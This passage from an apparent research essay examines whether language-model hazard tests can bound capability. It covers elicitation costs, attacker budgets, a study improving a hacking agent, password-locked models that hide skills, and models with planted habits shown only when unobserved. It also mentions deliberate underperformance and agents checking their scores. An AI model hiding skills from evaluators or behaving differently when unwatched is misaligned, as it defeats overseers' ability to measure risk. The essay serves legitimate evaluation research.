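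Morris and colleagues suggest this is because the two methods give the model different kinds of information. In RL, the useful signal is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the wording and other details of each solution, and nothing in the data marks which details matter. A tiny add-on may not have enough capacity for all of them.

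Twenty-six bytes hold about 26 characters of plain text, far too little to explain how to solve word problems. Most of the necessary knowledge must therefore have been in the fixed weights. Morris and colleagues propose that training may have changed only the model's style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

The finished update was only 208 bits, but finding it took a lot of training. In a single run, the researchers sampled four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. These 90,000 attempts gave the model up to 90,000 bits of feedback. The researchers also repeated the training at several learning rates.

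The increase from 76% to 91% may also overstate what training achieved. The results of a later set of experiments, on harder mathematics, list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version at 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. The 88.2% comes from another research group, so differences in the test set-up may explain why it is higher than 76%. If 88.2% is more accurate, the model had already shown most of the skill before RL began.

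The harder tests provide better evidence. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six benchmarks, including GSM8K, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 parameters raised it to 53.2%, and full training raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the average gain from full training.

Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, perhaps because of their architecture or because their pretraining text included similar problems. One Llama model reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500 trained parameters and barely improved with fewer than five.

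### Comparing examples, parameters and prompts

A thousand examples, 13 parameters and a long prompt are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on a common scale by asking for the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score when it can use the model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

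C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ.

The program may include compressed training examples, the weights of an add-on or a prompt. Ordinary software libraries do not count towards its length. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, but the length of any working program is an upper bound on it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested this on mathematics, translation and instruction following, using three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. For two of the models, they also compared versions from different stages of training. Pretraining made strong performance reachable, but getting the most out of the pretrained versions typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. The post-trained versions reached the same performance with much shorter programs.

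These results complicate the first premise of the argument from latent capability. A skill may be reachable from a pretrained model, yet the model may still need a gigabyte of further information to perform it well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite critics who found that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a good deal of further training. The critics take this as evidence against the idea that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities.

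The researchers could not find a principled combination of program length and score at which adaptation stops being superficial, so they study the trade-off between the two instead. An evaluator using EDL has the same problem. In the invented example, it makes sense to call 1.8 bits elicitation and 850 bits teaching, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them.

### Memorised answers

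If a benchmark appeared in the pretraining text, a small amount of training may help the model recall the answers rather than solve the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized MATH-500 by giving them only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the same Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly.

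Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably, even though random rewards don't indicate which answers are correct. A Llama model gained little or got worse. Much of Qwen's apparent improvement from RL came from adapting to a chat template that had lowered its initial score, which is similar to the format learning in the toy model.

The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen during pretraining. Random rewards did not reliably improve performance on these problems, while correct rewards steadily raised it above the researchers' estimate of the base model's ceiling. This is some evidence that RL can do more than retrieve memorised answers or fix the format, at least on arithmetic.

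EDL cannot distinguish memory from skill if the held-out questions were also in the pretraining text. A few training examples might prompt the model to recall answers to both the training and held-out questions, and the low EDL would look like elicitation of mathematical ability. Memorisation is not necessarily reassuring for hazard assessment, since a model that can recite a dangerous procedure does not need to work it out.

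Wu and colleagues report memorisation results for six benchmarks, but not for GSM8K, so their results do not show that memory explains the 13-parameter result. They do allow a rough check on the harder tests. Given 60% of each problem, the base Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH-500 problems exactly but only 0.4% of Minerva problems. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters of the instruction-following version, its score rose by 10 points on MATH-500 and by only 1.4 on Minerva. With 196 parameters, the Minerva gain was 11.4 points, close to the 12.9 from full training.

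Memory may therefore explain part of the success at 13 parameters, but probably not the success at 196. One benchmark is limited evidence, and the two problem sets differ in style and difficulty.

The same problem affects some of the evidence on repeated sampling. The base Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in the study by Yue and colleagues, completed four of them exactly in this test, so some of its successes may have been recall. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming and with Llama, so memorisation by Qwen is unlikely to explain the whole result.

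### What a small number of bits can hide

EDL depends on how the evaluator trains the model. Suppose the model with the latent skill trains at a much lower learning rate, and its loss falls linearly from 2.0 to 0.3 over 20 examples. Its EDL is then 17 bits instead of 1.8, although the starting weights are the same. An evaluator with a poor training method could therefore overestimate how much information a more skilled person would need. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same training algorithm when comparing models or tasks.

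The measure also requires labelled examples for training and more from the same source for testing. The correct label is clear for a multiple-choice question, but less obvious when many different programs could complete a cyberattack or several versions of a laboratory protocol could work.

The theory so far covers supervised fine-tuning, while the argument from latent capability is largely about RL. Donoway and colleagues say that extending the theory to RL will take further work. The 13-parameter experiment suggests that the difference between the two methods matters, since RL achieved much more than supervised training with an equally small update. The amount of information needed in supervised training may therefore not indicate how much RL would need.

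A model may lack a skill even if it needs only a few bits of information to gain it. Suppose a model can carry out every part of a procedure except one, which depends on a setting it has never seen. If there are 1,000 equally likely settings, identifying the right one takes only about 10 bits. Supplying the setting teaches the model something new, but the update may be as small as one that surfaces a latent skill. If the setting is secret, it could still be very difficult to obtain.

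A large EDL can be equally misleading about risk, because the missing information might amount to millions of bits and still be available in any university library. Similarly, how hard it is to relearn knowledge filtered out of the training data depends on whether the removed material is available elsewhere.

### Hazardous skills

No published work appears to have used EDL to measure whether a dangerous skill is latent or missing. The tasks listed in *Bits That Count* are all ordinary, and Donoway and colleagues list arithmetic and reasoning. *Bits That Count* proposes that such measurements could help evaluators find capabilities that someone might easily unlock in a deployed model, but its listed experiments do not test this on weapons or cyberattack tasks.

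Cybersecurity would be easier to start with, since evaluators can generate new exercises that were not in the pretraining text. In biology, the shortage of labelled data would be a serious constraint. If an evaluator split the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test evenly between training and testing, the model would be trained on 161 examples. If a skill required 500 separate facts, most of those facts would never appear in training, and the evaluator would see only the beginning of the learning curve.

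The choice of questions could also hide a narrow hazard. In another of their toy models, Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule improves average performance only in proportion to how often the rule applies. If a new skill saves 2 bits per answer but applies to 1% of the test questions, the average loss falls by 0.02 bits. An evaluator using a broad biology test might barely notice the improvement, even if that 1% contained the dangerous questions. A test containing only those questions would show the full 2-bit improvement, but experts would first have to write enough of them, and the developer would have to keep the resulting training set secure.

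## What it costs to surface a capability, and who can pay

A skill can be expensive to surface even if doing so takes only a few bits of information. Morris and colleagues needed 90,000 attempts at mathematics problems to find their 26-byte update, and they had to run the model for every attempt, supply the problems and check the answers. The argument from latent capability holds only if the total cost is small compared with the cost of pretraining and someone can pay it after release.

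### The components of cost

The cost has five main parts: compute, training data, expertise, a way to check answers, and hardware to run the finished model. Compute is the easiest to price. *Pricing*, the cloud company Together AI's 2026 price list, puts an Nvidia H100 chip at $3.99 an hour on demand, or $2.00 if the company may interrupt the job. At the on-demand price, the hypothetical team that trained an open-weight model for a week on eight chips would pay about $5,400.

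The team would also need training data. Thousands of competition mathematics problems are free online with their answers, but few people could write good questions about a hazardous laboratory procedure. If the team needed 500 questions, and an expert took an hour over each at $100 an hour, the questions would cost $50,000, about nine times as much as the compute. The team would also have to find an expert willing to write them.

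Checking the answers can cost far more than that. If an expert had to mark them, 90,000 answers at ten minutes each would cost $1.5 million at the same rate. The team could use another model as the marker, but RL would then reward any mistakes the marker accepts.

Expertise is harder to price. Someone has to choose the training settings and notice when a run has gone wrong, and a failed run costs as much as a successful one. The users also need enough hardware to run the trained model. A shortage of any one of these can stop a project, even if its compute bill is only a few thousand dollars.

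### Eight GPU-hours on a hacking benchmark

Most of the costs of surfacing a capability are lowest in cybersecurity, where checking results is often automatic. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight GPU-hours on H100 chips, which cost less than $36 at the price the paper used. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The agent combined an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with software that let the model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next.

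The attacker in this study could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge, and learned only from the agent's own attempts. Wei and colleagues allowed five ways to improve the agent:

- repeat a failed task from the beginning;
- let each attempt run for more rounds of commands;
- have the model read its last failed attempt and write advice to add to the next prompt;
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks;
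- have the model rewrite the agent's workflow, the code that organises its planning and use of tools.

How much these methods help depends on whether the attacker can reset the target. An attacker with a copy of a program can attack it, fail and start again from the same state as often as the budget allows. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords does not return to its earlier state, so Wei and colleagues assume the attacker gets one attempt. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand, for example by practising on a replica of the target.

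The researchers tested the agent on capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to find a hidden string of text called the flag. The main set, InterCode CTF, comes from a competition for high-school students. The researchers removed ten broken tasks and used 54 of the remaining tasks for practice and 36 for testing.

The agent started with a score of 58% for a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. With the eight GPU-hours, the best method improved on this by more than 40% in relative terms, which means a score above 81%. The average number of failed tasks that Wei and colleagues report for each method gives the following scores:

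| Method | Test tasks solved, out of 36 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, one attempt | 19.8 | 55% |
| Up to 30 rounds, one attempt | 20.9 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes, one attempt | 19.2 | 53% |
| Workflow rewritten twice, one attempt | 22.8 | 63% |
| Ten plain attempts | 29.0 | 81% |
| Ten attempts with refined prompts | 29.3 | 81% |

The original agent's 55% and 58% come from different sets of runs, which gives some idea of the noise.

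Nearly all the improvement came from repeated attempts. With refined prompts, the agent completed about one more task than with plain repetition after five attempts, but only 0.3 more after ten. The budget was enough for up to 33 plain attempts or 15 with refined prompts.

Training contributed little. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 33 successful attempts, and the whole process took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours. They report that the fine-tuned model beat the original on the test tasks, but by their own failure counts it solved slightly fewer. OpenAI also got only a small gain from extra cyber training of its open model gpt-oss. The best result in the table against a target that does not reset is 63%, which came from rewriting the workflow and took about 5.5 GPU-hours.

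This is good evidence that a single-attempt score can badly understate what an attacker with little money could achieve with the same weights. It is weaker evidence about surfacing latent skills through training, and the benchmark is small and easy. Treating the 36 tasks as a sample of similar tasks gives a score of 81% a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Wei and colleagues publish narrower intervals because theirs reflect variation between attempts but not between tasks.

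On harder exercises, with a single attempt at each task, the agent solved about 6.5 of the 200 tasks in a university competition set and 2.6 of the 40 in Cybench. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 rounds changed each figure by less than one task. Every exercise has a solution and a program that confirms it, while a real system may have no weakness the agent can find and may have staff watching for intruders.

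In other ways the study probably understates the risk. Real attackers can search the web, read the failed attempts themselves and use RL. The model also dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current open models could do.

### Nine dollars of reinforcement learning

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used RL to train low-rank add-ons for a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used two L40S chips, which rent for about $1 an hour each. Their best version solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, up from seven. Reproducing it would cost $8 for training and $1 for testing.

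The $9 price covers a single saved version of the model, which the researchers found by testing many. Saving and testing every version from that run cost $31, and all the experiments together cost $526. Some of the improvement may also be luck, since they picked the version with the best benchmark results. When they retested three public models that another group had trained from the same starting point, two solved eight of the AIME problems and the third solved 13.

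Even $526 is a small sum, but other people had already paid for most of what the training needed. DeepSeek had trained the starting model on worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, and it already scored 82.6% on MATH500. The training problems were public, with answers a computer could check. Wang and colleagues also took their code and most of their settings from earlier open projects, which saved them an expensive search for settings that worked. A team working on a hazardous skill might have the same code and chips but lack suitable problems and an automatic way to check the answers.

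### Prices for large models

Tse and colleagues object that the largest open-weight models are expensive to train and serve, which is true for anyone who has to buy the hardware. Zhang puts the price of one H100 at roughly $40,000, so a machine with eight costs at least $320,000.

Customers of a fine-tuning service do not need to buy hardware. One such service, Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, opened to everyone in December 2025 and added Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The cloud vendor Beam (2026) listed Tinker's prices for July 2026 and warned that they change often.

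Two hypothetical jobs illustrate these prices. In the first, a customer fine-tunes a model with three passes over 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in total. In the second, a customer does an RL run with 100,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, and pays once to generate the billion tokens and again to train on them.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning, Together AI | RL run, Tinker |
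|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | $6 | $850 |
| gpt-oss-120B | $38 | $1,600 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $84 | $14,100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $225 | $10,300 |

The RL prices don't include processing the prompts, checking the answers or repeating failed runs. If each attempt took 100,000 tokens, as a long hacking task might, the Kimi run would cost about $103,000, which is still around 0.05% of a $200 million pretraining bill.

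Running the resulting model is also affordable, at least for a while. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 500 gigabytes, which fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s. Renting those chips for 30 days at the on-demand price costs about $23,000. The weights of gpt-oss-120B take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on one chip.

The objection is stronger for the newest models. Together AI serves Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but does not list them for fine-tuning. Anyone who wants to train a model that no service offers for fine-tuning has to rent a cluster and know how to run it. High prices and missing services reduce the number of people who can pay for fine-tuning, but a trillion parameters no longer limits it to large companies.

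### The actors

Zhang proposes that developers describe the people they are worried about by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the hazardous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Technical sophistication has five tiers, from people who can only write prompts to pioneers who extend what the field can do, and only the top two include the ability to change a model's weights.

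Zhang puts a dedicated set of chips for fine-tuning in the $50,000 to $1 million tier, based on their purchase price. Renting eight chips for a week falls in the tier below. The difference between buying and renting matters because nearly all of the 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe examined in a study Zhang cites cost less than $50,000. Large-scale malicious fine-tuning, which Zhang puts at $1 million to $10 million, would exceed the budgets of almost all of them.

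The developer has the fewest constraints. It has the weights, chips, staff and often the training data, and it may train a model further just to improve the product. It can spend more on this than any attacker could afford, so an old test result may be weak evidence about the updated model. But the developer also decides when to release the update and can test it again first.

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service needs much less skill and no hardware, but the developer keeps the weights and can inspect the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains that Tinker, a service for open models, also removes some of the need for expertise by handling scheduling, resource allocation and recovery from chip failures. Services for open models give customers more freedom. Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure* reports that Tinker's customers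 can download their trained weights. After that, the provider can no longer see how they use the model.

For someone who steals a model's weights to surface a capability, most of the money and effort goes into the theft. Zhang summarises five levels of attacker that the research organisation RAND uses to assess the security of model weights, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. The second level is a skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the third covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy that the people who would gain most from help with biological or chemical weapons are unlikely to be a serious threat at the third level. This is plausible if the thief keeps the weights, but publishing them would let people who could never have stolen the model use it too.

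People who download open weights are the most varied group. One of Zhang's example profiles is a gang of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million and up to a week to work. They can build software around a model but cannot train one. They could still use four of the five methods that Wei and colleagues tested, including all those that clearly helped. Time is also a problem, since preparing data and running RL might take longer than a week.

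Another profile is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone, with access to a university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. This student could not train a large model or afford to rent the chips to run one for long. A well-resourced team with its own engineers and biologists could do both, and could write and check its own training questions. Few such teams exist, and the more expert a team is, the less it may need a model's help.

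### One person can pay for everyone

These differences between actors shrink if someone skilled trains a model and publishes it. Suppose a team spends $10,000 on RL and uploads the modified weights. The next user pays nothing for data, training or checking, and needs only enough skill to run a downloaded model. If a website hosts the model, they only need to be able to write a prompt.

People can make a capability widely available without intending harm. Wang and colleagues released their code, training logs and trained models so that other researchers could build on them, and anyone can now use the improved models without paying to train them. Skill in planning or programming can help with both harmless and harmful tasks. Low-rank add-ons make sharing easier because the publisher can upload a small file for others to combine with the original weights.

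Users of published weights may struggle to tell a good modification from one that is broken or deliberately sabotaged. The weights also do not provide a laboratory, materials or practical experience.

Zhang recommends that testers match their effort to the attacker they have in mind, using only prompts for a basic user and fine-tuning for an expert. This makes sense for a closed model, but with open weights it could seriously understate what a basic user can do, because that user may be running an expert's modified version. A developer worried about novices should therefore modify the model as skillfully as anyone likely to publish a modified version, then measure how much the result helps a novice.

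### Costs can fall after release

The cost of improving a released model changes over time, even though its weights stay the same. In January 2026, researchers reported using outputs of safeguarded frontier models to recover about 40% of a capability gap in an open model. The results of the study by Wei and colleagues don't account for this kind of help, because the attacker in that study could use nothing stronger than the model under test.

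As other models advance, they can reduce several of these costs at once by supplying better training data, marking answers more reliably and doing more of the engineering. In the hypothetical laboratory case, the expert's questions cost $50,000 and the compute about $5,400. If later tools cut the cost of the questions by 90%, the total would fall from about $55,000 to about $10,000, even if chip prices stayed the same. A team that could not afford to improve the model at its release might be able to a year later.

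A developer who estimates what outsiders can do with a model and $50,000 also needs to specify when they would spend the money. The estimate should rise over time as costs fall, but the added danger from that model may not. If a later open model already has the skill, an attacker has little reason to spend even $10,000 improving the old one. Falling costs matter most while the released model is still among the best that outsiders can train, especially if more capable closed models could help them improve it.

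## Whether a failed test shows that a capability is absent

The effort needed to elicit a skill matters to a hazard test only if the testers have not already made it. The fourth premise of the argument from latent capability is that, before release, the evaluator did not elicit the skill as fully as someone else can afterwards. A developer who rejects this premise will usually point to a test that the model failed and to how hard the testers tried. The strength of this reply depends on what the testers tried and who they expect to try next.

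### What success and failure show

A model's failure to break into a test system does not show that it lacks the ability. Testers would have to show that no prompt, tool or course of training within an attacker's reach would work, and they can try only some of them. If the model does break in, they can conclude that it is able to break into that system once they have ruled out a leaked answer, a lucky guess and a faulty checker.

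In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe success on a test as a lower bound on what the model can do. They add that even this bound is most secure for tasks similar to those tested. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on other questions from the same collection, but it could perform quite differently against real systems.

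A failed test is still evidence that a model lacks a skill, and its strength depends on how often the testers' methods would reveal the skill if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous latent skill. If the methods would reveal such a skill 80% of the time, a failed test lowers that chance to 17%. If they would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

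Trying a second method helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the second method also detects the capability 80% of the time when it is present, and the two methods are independent, a second failure would lower the chance that the model has the capability from 17% to about 4%. If both methods relied on the same poor training examples, the second failure might add no evidence.

Nobody knows these detection rates for natural skills, because measuring them would require a list of the skills that past tests missed. As partial substitutes, researchers can look for cases in which a later test found a skill that an earlier one missed, or they can hide a skill in a model and see which methods recover it. A model might also underperform deliberately. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues from a formal model that behavioural tests alone cannot show that an ability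 is absent in that case.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and its accessible capability. Because the cost of improving a model falls over time, accessible capability depends on the date as well as on the actor and the budget. If M is the measured score and A(a, b, t) is the highest score that actor a could reach with budget b by date t, then

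elicitation gap = A(a, b, t) − M.

The hypothetical open-weight model scored 10% before release and 45% after a week of training, so the gap for the team that trained it was 35 points. If the developer had done its own training first and measured 50%, the gap for that team would have been −5 points. The measured score would then have been an upper bound on what the team could achieve, but not necessarily on what a national laboratory with $10 million and a library of unpublished protocols could achieve.

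An absolute upper bound on a model's capability would have to hold for every actor, budget and date. A team with an unlimited budget could teach a model almost anything, so the only safe absolute bound on a test marked out of 100 is 100. A relative upper bound applies only under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that no group with less than $50,000 could raise the model above 50% on a particular test before the end of 2026. That claim could be wrong, but experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

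Benchmarks can understate what a model can do, partly because of how they are built. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model's average performance from the most it can achieve, and only the average requires a large sample of tasks to measure. An agent may fail a task because of a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server unrelated to the skill being tested. An evaluator can remove such obstacles by hand in five tasks, but doing so in hundreds is impractical. An attacker who cares about one target would remove them too.

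### The same model at 5% and 100%

The best-known natural example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark that includes buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data to a block of memory than it can hold. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of these flaws in the original tests. Project Naptime later gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

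Scaffolding therefore accounts for 66 percentage points of the rise and repetition for the other 29. An evaluator who took 5% as a measure of the model's ability would have badly underestimated what a competent programmer could do with it without changing its weights. Further training without better software around the model might also have missed much of this gain.

This is one type of flaw in one benchmark, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is. Barnett and Thiergart note that on other benchmarks, scores for an unchanged model have often risen steadily rather than jumped. Still, the case shows that the test set-up can cause a very low score, and that the people who designed it may not notice.

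### Skills that researchers hid themselves

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested which training methods recover a hidden skill. They trained models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong performance without using the password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they knew exactly how much performance there was to recover.

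They used four tasks and set aside 30% of the problems in each for recovering the skill and 20% for measuring the result.

| Task | Model with the hidden skill | Problems | Recovery from good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Deepseek-7B-Coder | 3,837 | Nearly complete, and often most of it from one demonstration |
| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | 12,500 | Nearly complete, and often most of it from one demonstration |
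| Explaining errors in programs | Deepseek-7B-Coder | 3,726 | Quick at first, but well short of complete |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | 15,439 | Nearly complete, but most of it took a few hundred demonstrations |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions took longer because each answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. This is a problem for hazard testing, which relies heavily on multiple-choice questions and has few questions to spare for training.

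The quality of the demonstrations made a large difference. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew in 2024, when it tested Claude 3 for weapons and cyber skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the demonstrations come from a model less capable than the tested model could be, the tested model's score after training may be too low.

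Fine-tuning a model on 512 demonstrations from a single area often unlocked its hidden skills in others. In mathematics, the skill returned fully across topics and difficulty levels. On the multiple-choice test, the amount recovered varied by subject. In a model with both programming and mathematics hidden, training on either could unlock the other. This usually worked even when each subject was hidden behind its own password.

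This may help evaluators who have many harmless examples and few dangerous ones, but only if the harmless examples come from a subject in which the model is also hiding its skill. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others. Similarly, an evaluator who fine-tunes a model on ordinary programming, which it already does well when asked, may learn little about a suppressed ability to write attacks.

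Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the skills without any good demonstrations, using only a way to tell right answers from wrong. In one method, expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems in each round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. Fifty rounds, or 32,000 answers, recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors, but much less in mathematics.

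The likely reason is that the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which was very bad at the mathematics problems, so this form of RL rarely had a correct solution to reward. When the researchers made a locked model produce random tokens instead, RL recovered nothing. A failed RL run can mean that the skill is absent, or that the model showed it too rarely for training to reinforce it.

### How natural skills may differ

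The password experiments provide detection rates, which are missing for natural skills, but these rates may be too optimistic. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that checks for the password and then selects a way of answering. Training can undo this rule with very small changes to the model. A natural skill may depend on the context in more complicated ways, or may consist of several parts that the model has never combined.

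Greenblatt and colleagues list two other differences between their experiments and real cases. They first trained the strong models to do well on each task, which may have made the hidden skill unusually prominent and so easier to recover. They also trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, so even a locked model made recognisable attempts that RL could improve. A real model may not make such attempts.

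How a skill was hidden also affects how easily it can be recovered. In a toy experiment with transformers of 18 million parameters, models that had learned the password rule from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level of recovery as models that had learned it later through fine-tuning. The number was still small, but most of the larger experiments hid the skill through fine-tuning, which is easier to undo.

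Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises a deeper problem. Researchers can hide a skill only if they already know how to make the model show it. An experiment of this kind therefore cannot include skills that nobody knows how to elicit, which are the ones evaluators most need to know about. The essay still treats success across several different kinds of hidden skill as fairly strong evidence, provided there is also a good theoretical reason to expect the method to work.

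The essay also questions whether human demonstrations bring out a model's best performance. It cites RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants. An agent trained to copy the humans might do worse than one left to its own strategy. In a hazard test, expert demonstrations could therefore lower the measured score without any obvious sign to the evaluator.

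### Training a small part of the model

If a model shows a behaviour after fine-tuning, the evaluator still has to work out whether the model already had it. To test this, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune only a randomly chosen fraction of a LoRA add-on's parameters on examples of a behaviour and measure how much of it the model learns. Every model learns the behaviour if all the parameters are trained, and none does if too few are. Between these extremes, a model that already has the behaviour should learn it more readily than one that does not.

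The measure is the model's score after restricted training divided by its score after unrestricted training. If a judge gives a model 32 points for showing the behaviour after restricted training and 50 after unrestricted training, the ratio is 0.64.

The researchers first made five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a bad habit, such as flattering users or leaving out clear risks, that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They paired each version with a control. They then tried ten kinds of adversarial prompt, with 100 responses per model for each, but could not distinguish the models with hidden habits from their controls. After they trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, the model with the hidden habit showed more of it than its control in all five pairs. The method also worked on seven models from another research project, distinguishing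 them from the Qwen3-14B model they were based on, although Kane and colleagues had selected those seven partly because their hidden behaviour was clear.

The evidence from ordinary open-weight models is more interesting because nobody had planted anything in them. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

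This is a promising way to give a failed test more weight. If a model learns a dangerous skill no faster than a control known to lack it, the skill is less likely to be latent. But Kane and colleagues studied habits the models were clearly capable of, not skills they might lack. The right fraction of parameters also varies. Gemma 3 27B needed 15–25% to express distress fully in one experiment and only 5% in another. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. An evaluator would also still need examples of the dangerous skill and a suitable control model.

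### How much published studies disclose

A reader can judge how much a failed test means only if the testers describe what they did. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, scientific reasoning and other applied fields. They used a language model to extract the details of each study and checked a sample of the results against human judgements.

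Among the 524 papers with available full text that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 111 (21%) stated whether the mode was on. Of the papers that tested a model that could use tools, only 5.6% stated whether it had access to any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (about 1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. Yet roughly half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the particular models tested.

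Many of the models were also out of date. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150, the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not include a test date, so the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 usable papers that did include a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

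These figures measure whether studies reported their settings and how old the models were, but not how many studies under-elicited their models, since a team may use the best settings and fail to mention them. To illustrate how much poor settings could lower a score, Gringras and Salahshoor start from a published score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and apply nine downgrades in turn, ending at 9.9%. Only three of the nine are based on direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those three also involves a switch to an older model, so the total drop is little more than a guess.

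Given the audit's findings, a published claim that language models cannot do something is usually poor evidence that they lack the skill, because readers cannot estimate how likely the test was to find it. The audit did not cover developers' hazard tests, which may be more thorough.

### The dispute over upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. They argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance, since more training, better scaffolding or a new way of interacting with it could always turn a failure into a success. They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task may look safe, yet still learn the skills it lacks while working on the task.

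Barnett and Thiergart make an exception in principle for misuse by people. Here the evaluator needs to consider only what people can get the model to do, so a failed test can be useful evidence if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators might be better if they have a version without refusal training or can fine-tune the model when attackers cannot. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations do not meet this condition. Their objection therefore rules out absolute bounds on what a model can do, but whether tests can set bounds relative to what attackers can elicit depends on whether evaluators are better at elicitation.

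Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Theirs is an inability argument, which means that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. For cyberattacks, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Name an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical person without security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
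2. Choose tasks that stand in for the real work, such as capture-the-flag exercises.
3. Measure how well people at different levels of skill do on those tasks without the model.
4. Show that the model does not raise the non-expert to the next level, which the template calls a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. Show that the testers did not under-elicit the model.

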